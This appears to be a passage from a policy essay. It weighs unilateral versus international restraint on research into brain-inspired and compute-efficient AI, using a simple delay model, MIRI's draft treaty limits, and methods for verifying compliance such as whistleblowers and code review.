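Scarce chips give companies a commercial reason to look for better algorithms, and China's leaders also have a strategic one. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee that if the race to general AI depended on computing power alone, the United States would have the decisive advantage. A country in China's position should be looking for ways to compete that depend less on chips.

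There is little direct evidence that export controls pushed China towards brain-inspired AI. The Washington Times reports that the controls have forced Chinese researchers to weigh systems different from those being developed in the West. The SpikingBrain team trained its models on Chinese-made chips, and DeepSeek's engineers economised on computing power while working under the controls. But brain-inspired AI became a Chinese priority years before the controls began in October 2022, and nearly all of CSET's 850 papers must have been under way by then. The controls probably strengthened an existing interest. A better test would compare Chinese and foreign papers on efficient training before and after October 2022, as economists did for stem cell research.

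If controls do have this effect, the limits that are the reason for the proposal also encourage China, which is outside it, to search harder. Supporters should therefore expect c to rise there over time, whatever its current value.

### Less careful rivals and open papers

Opponents of one-sided restraint fear that somebody less careful will make the discovery. With s at 0.3, the restrained group would have made it 30% of the time without restraint, but with restraint others always make it. Suppose that the discovery leads to disaster 10% of the time in the group's hands and 15% of the time in anyone else's. Restraint then raises the risk from 13.5% to 15%, so it is worthwhile only if the 1.8 extra years lower the risk by at least 1.5 points. If the others are just as careful, restraint does not add this risk.

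It is not clear whether Chinese scientists are less careful. Zeng Yi, who builds spiking networks at the Institute of Automation, also directs a centre on the ethics and governance of AI. Zhu wants to build values into the system from the beginning, which sounds a little like Byrnes's argument for working out social instincts first. But Hannas and colleagues point out that those values would suit the Communist Party. An AI that reliably obeyed a government could still be dangerous to everyone else.

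Unlike supporters of delay, the CSET analysts want Washington to fund alternatives to language models, including brain-inspired ones, because they worry that American companies have nothing else to turn to if language models fall short. That advice makes sense if the main danger is losing a race. But if it is that an efficient algorithm spreads beyond anyone's control, an American discovery would be nearly as bad as a Chinese one, because a short rule would soon leak. And if China found the algorithm first and published it, American companies could run it on far more chips than Chinese companies could.

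The case for restraint is stronger if the restraint covers publication. Chinese companies have built nearly all of their language models on the transformer, which Google's researchers published openly. Spiking language models have a similar history. Guoqi Li of the SpikingBrain team co-authored the 2023 paper on SpikeGPT, a much smaller spiking language model, with Jason Eshraghian of the University of California, Santa Cruz. Eshraghian also co-authored *NeuroAI and Beyond* with Zador.

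The model can include this effect. If a fraction k of the other groups' progress depends on reading the restrained group's papers, and the group stops both working and publishing, the discovery takes T / (1 − s(1 − c) − k(1 − s)) years. With k at 0.2 and the other values as before, the delay rises from 1.8 years to 4.1. If the group kept working but published nothing, the delay would be 1.6 years, almost as long as if it had stopped and others had replaced half its work. It would also keep about a one-in-three chance of making the discovery itself.

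Nobody has measured k. CSET found that foreign institutions contributed to at most 14% of its 850 Chinese papers, and concluded that foreign help supports the research without driving it. But a count of affiliations misses a scientist in Beijing who reads an American paper and builds on it. The gain from secrecy looks modest at the frontier of AI. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, rivals would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind.

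Secrecy also carries risks. CSET warns that countries which can't read each other's journals will assume the worst, as Americans did in the 1950s when they wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the United States. They will then spy to find out. A narrow rule on publication is therefore easier to defend than a broad one.

### Limits that cover research as well as chips

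Joint restraint avoids most of these problems, because s gets close to 1 and few others remain to make up the loss. In MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most developed proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They want the two countries to lead a coalition that would press all others to join.

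Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. It also restricts research that would dramatically reduce the computation needed for general AI. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for making an exception:

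- Better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability, so inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers.
- Progress sometimes jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone saved a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and a jump gives little warning.
- A different approach to AI might need far less computation than today's, and the limits on chips would not survive its success.

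The last reason is the argument for this proposal, and the draft allows for it. The draft does not restrict brain-inspired AI or connectomics at the outset, but the coalition could add them if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A technical body would classify research as monitored or banned. Governments could not fund, teach or publish banned research, a severe rule for a university neuroscience department. Research on medical diagnosis and other specific applications would be exempt, but basic research on synapses is neither a specific application nor clearly AI.

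The research limits matter because the hardware limits leave a gap. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would perform 10^24 FLOP, Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation over a human lifetime, in about four years, and his low estimate of 10^22 in two weeks. If Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is right, training brain-like AI without approval would be illegal, but ten H100s would be enough to do it and no inspector would be monitoring them.

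### Checking that nobody is working on an idea

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying limits on research, but he calls clusters of fewer than eight H100 chips "effectively undetectable". About half of the innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more hardware than that to develop. Larger test runs are easier to find, but an efficient learning rule might not need them.

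Scher sees whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as the best hope for catching secret projects. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also review the code for training runs in monitored data centres and look for unfamiliar methods. These reviews wouldn't catch a small group training on its own chips, but they would keep anyone from running a secret algorithm on the world's largest computers.

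Arms control offers a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. His defection supports Scher's confidence in informers, but a team of five looking for a learning rule has far fewer potential informers than a weapons programme of that size.

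Frontier AI depends on fairly few people, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands by Scher's estimate, so governments could interview many of them. Including everyone who studies how synapses change would add a large part of neuroscience. An interviewer could ask a scientist what experiments she has done but could not establish what she thinks about in private. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. AI systems that do research would add to the problem because people can easily copy them and run them in secret, though reading an AI's working notes raises fewer objections than reading a person's.

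Imperfect enforcement could still slow the field a great deal, because most scientists obey the law and most investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. At 10%, a ten-year wait would become a hundred years in the delay model. If the ban only halved effort, the wait would still double to twenty years, far more than one country could achieve alone. Scher admits that his guess has little basis. Much of the effort he has in mind also comes from companies, which would be easier to deter than a curious neuroscientist or a government weapons laboratory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists as an open question how international a halt has to be, and how soon.

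Neither government has proposed anything like this. According to Axios, after President Trump's summit with President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announced terms include no limits on research, and Trump said the same weekend that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. Before the visit, analysts at CNAS, a Washington think tank, had listed access to chips among the large decisions still ahead (*Sharper*, 2026), so the two sides have yet to settle even the limits that the proposal assumes.

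The two governments could make modest use of the incident channel by agreeing to warn each other if someone in either country found a way to train capable AI with a few dozen chips, since both would then lose control over who can train such AI. Neither would have to inspect the other's laboratories or define in advance which ideas are forbidden. A government that hoped to exploit the discovery would have a strong reason to keep quiet, so the agreement would be most useful when the result was about to leak anyway.
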